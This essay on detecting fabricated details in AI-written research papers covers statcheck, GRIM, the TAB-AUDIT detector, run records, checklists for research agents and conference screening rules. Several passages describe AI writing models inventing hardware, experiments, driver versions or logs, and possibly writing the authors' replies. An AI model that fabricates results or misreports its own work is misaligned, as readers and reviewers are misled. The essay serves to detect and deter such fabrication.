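Psychologists have used similar tests on reported results for years. The program statcheck recomputes p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. Suppose a paper reports a t-test with 28 degrees of freedom, t = 2.20 and p = 0.01. The degrees of freedom and t determine p, which should be 0.036. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study that used statcheck to recompute about a quarter of a million p-values and found at least one mismatch in around half of the papers. Most people would attribute many of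 these to typing and rounding errors, so a failed check doesn't by itself show misconduct.

The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is possible for the sample size. If 17 people each answer with a whole number, their total is a whole number too. A total of 58 gives an average of 3.41 and a total of 59 gives 3.47, so a reported average of 3.45 is impossible.

The same reasoning applies to some machine learning results. On a test set of 200 examples, each example is worth 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, so one run can score 87.0% or 87.5% but not 87.3%. An average over three runs can be 87.3%, because 524 correct answers out of 600 is 87.33%. A reviewer can sometimes use this to check the reported number of seeds. If a paper reports one seed and 87.3%, the authors may have averaged several runs, dropped some examples or used a different metric. The check is of little use on large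 test sets, where almost any rounded score is possible.

*TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) checks whether a paper's tables resemble invented ones, whereas Statcheck and GRIM check for numbers that can't be right. It uses a language model to measure how predictable a table's headings and labels are, and does the same separately for its digits. Invented tables tend to have conventional headings but unusual digits. They also contain more repeated values and tidier progressions than real ones. A classifier combines these signs into one score for the paper.

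Huang and colleagues trained and tested the method on 1,012 papers by people and 976 that GPT-4o had written without running any experiments. They set the threshold to flag about 5% of the human papers. At that setting, the method caught 93% of the GPT-4o papers in the test set. It caught only 22% of papers by the newer GPT-5.2, which it had not seen in training.

At those rates, most accusations would be false unless fabrication were very common. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions contain tables invented by a model like GPT-5.2. The method would flag about 11 of them, along with about 51 honest papers, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. Huang and colleagues recommend it only for choosing which papers to examine by hand. It offers little help with invented experimental details, since a paper with real results and an invented GPU has nothing unusual in its tables.

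### A false claim that passes every test

These tests work best on large experiments, because small ones rarely come near a limit. By the formula above, which isn't exact for every kind of network, training a network with 100,000 parameters on 10 million data points takes about 6 × 10¹² operations. A V100 could do that in less than half a second even with 32-bit numbers, so any training time of a second or more is possible. The model needs about 1.6 MB of memory, which fits on any GPU of the past two decades.

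The denoising paper describes an experiment of this kind, with training times of about a minute. The V100 it reports using existed, worked with PyTorch 1.9, had ample memory and was fast enough, so the sentence passes every test even though it is false. Passing them shows only that the experiment could have happened as described, so someone has to ask the authors what was actually done.

### What to request, and how to ask

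The most useful file is the run record. If none exists, the reviewer should ask for the raw logs and the final configuration of each run in the paper. Raw logs often contain more information than authors expect. For example, the card's name, "Tesla V100-SXM2-32GB", appears in both forum logs about bfloat16 because the software printed it in a warning or error message, though nobody had set out to record the hardware.

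Ding and colleagues set a sensible standard for such files in a checklist for papers about research agents. A repository link counts only if the repository includes the environment, scripts and data needed to rerun the result. A trace must contain the seed and the full record of prompts, tool calls, models and outputs, rather than a screenshot or a selected excerpt.

The checklist has eight items. For five of them, Ding and colleagues measured how many of 24 research systems already meet each one. They proposed the other three without measuring them.

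| Item | Systems that meet it |
|---|---|
| States where people intervened | 88% |
| Releases code | 83% |
| States the number of attempts and how the authors chose the result | 67% |
| Releases seeds or execution traces | 38% |
| Explains how it checked that ideas were new | 38% |
| Gives the source and tuning of the methods it compares against | Not measured |
| Uses a reviewer independent of the system that wrote the paper | Not measured |
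| Registers its hypotheses in advance | Not measured |

The 38% figure for seeds or traces is rough because it represents only nine systems, and the survey covers systems rather than individual papers. Ding and colleagues also didn't test whether the released code runs. Still, many users of these systems probably won't have a trace ready if a reviewer requests one.

None of the eight items covers the hardware. Ding and colleagues credit the first AI Scientist, one of the nine systems, with releasing code, prompts, seeds and traces. But its template never recorded the GPU model, so even a complete release of its files might not have exposed the false V100 claim. Anyone requesting files therefore has to name the fact in doubt as well as the type of file.

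The wording affects the answer. "Please add the driver version" invites an AI writing model to make one up, as the reviews of Jr. AI Scientist's drafts did with missing experiments. "The hardware appears to be fabricated" makes an honest author defensive about what may be a copying error. A better request states the conflict, asks for a file and makes it easy to admit that nobody knows:

> The paper reports that training took four days on one V100. We estimate finishing in that time would need 2.8 times the card's maximum speed. Could you send the log or run record showing the GPU model, the number of GPUs, and the start and end times? If nobody recorded the GPU, could you tell us and change the sentence to say so?

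A file such as a training log is better evidence than a statement in the authors' reply, because the same model that wrote the paper may also write the reply. A model can make up a log too, so the reviewer can check that the timestamps agree with the stated training time, and that the time per step multiplied by the number of steps gives roughly the same total. For an important claim, the reviewer can ask for a record that somebody else holds, such as the computing cluster's accounting data or a cloud provider's invoice.

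Logs may contain user names, folder names and cluster names, which would identify the authors in an anonymous review. The authors can black these out, or send the files to an editor who isn't bound by anonymity. They shouldn't rewrite the log as a summary, because the reviewer would then be reading more prose instead of the original record.

If the authors can't produce a file, the claim remains unverified, which isn't the same as false.

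### What conferences check

Conferences already have several rules that could apply to invented details. On reproducibility checklists, authors state whether the paper contains certain information. These checklists have probably helped make hardware descriptions more common, but an answer such as "yes, see Appendix B" is correct even if Appendix B names the wrong GPU.

In artifact evaluation, a separate committee examines the authors' code and data, usually after the paper is accepted, and tries to run the code. This can expose missing files, wrong settings and results that the committee can't reproduce. But the committee normally uses its own machines, so a successful run doesn't show which GPU the authors used.

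Under AI-use disclosure rules, authors declare how they used language models. At ICLR 2026, authors were responsible for everything a model wrote for them, and the conference announced that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed use. The same policy banned false claims and fabricated data, whether or not a model had produced them. A reviewer may look harder at a paper that discloses AI use, but can't tell from the disclosure which sentences have a source.

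The strictest checks so far concern references. ICLR (2026) describes a system, used in its 2026 review process, that extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and on the web. The system produced many false alarms. For example, it flagged a real paper with a non-English title because the citing authors had translated the title into English. Area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee groups of papers, therefore checked the flagged references, and the program chairs then rechecked them all. At least three people reviewed each paper with a flagged reference. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference, turning it down without completing the normal review, but allowed authors to appeal.

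ICLR desk-rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions (4%) for all reasons combined. It attributes this high number partly to the reference checks but doesn't say how many rejections they led to.

| Rule | What somebody checks | Would it catch a false "V100"? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility checklist | Whether the paper includes the information | No |
| Artifact evaluation | Whether the code runs and supports the results | Only if the files name the GPU |
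| AI-use disclosure | Whether the authors declared their use of AI | No |
| Reference screening | Whether each cited work exists | No |

References are easier to check than hardware. A program can look up a cited title in a public database without contacting the authors, but no public database lists the GPU used for each experiment. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Science at LLM Speed*, points out that a cited document either exists or doesn't, while few other questions in research are so clear-cut.

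An invented GPU name is usually also the name of a real product, so a search for "NVIDIA V100" confirms only that NVIDIA made such a card. The closest equivalent among references is a real paper cited for something it doesn't contain, which Meiklejohn lists as a separate kind of failure. A search for the title would find that paper but wouldn't show that the citation is wrong.

### The cost of stricter rules

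Conferences could require a run record for every experiment and reject papers whose hardware or settings don't match it. This would deter careless authors and give reviewers something to check. Checking only accepted papers looks better than checking the record in every review, because it would take much less time. ICLR's reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews in 2026, and an extra half hour on each would have added about 38,000 hours. Spending half an hour on each of the 5,355 accepted papers would have taken about 2,700 hours, and a program could do most of the comparisons.

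A conference that waits until after acceptance to check run records should give authors time to correct any problems it finds. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, looked for nonexistent references while preparing its accepted 2026 papers for publication. It found them in over 100 papers, confirmed them by hand and rejected the papers, although some authors may already have made travel plans.

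The penalty should also depend on what the error changes. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that GPTZero found hallucinated citations in at least 53 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025. The NeurIPS board replied that an incorrect reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. ICLR and ACL were stricter, which is reasonable for references because authors can easily confirm that a cited paper exists. The board's view fits a wrong GPU name better. That error calls for a correction in a paper about a tiny model, but it may undermine the main result of a paper that claims record training speed.

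Rejecting papers for unverifiable details would be a mistake because it would punish authors who lost a log, used a shared service that assigns GPUs automatically, or work for a company that won't disclose its machines. Worse, it would reward invention, since an author who writes "we did not record the GPU" would fail, while one whose model invents "V100" would pass unless somebody found a contradiction. Any form that requires the GPU name should therefore allow "not recorded", and authors who choose it should have to remove only the claims that depend on the missing fact.
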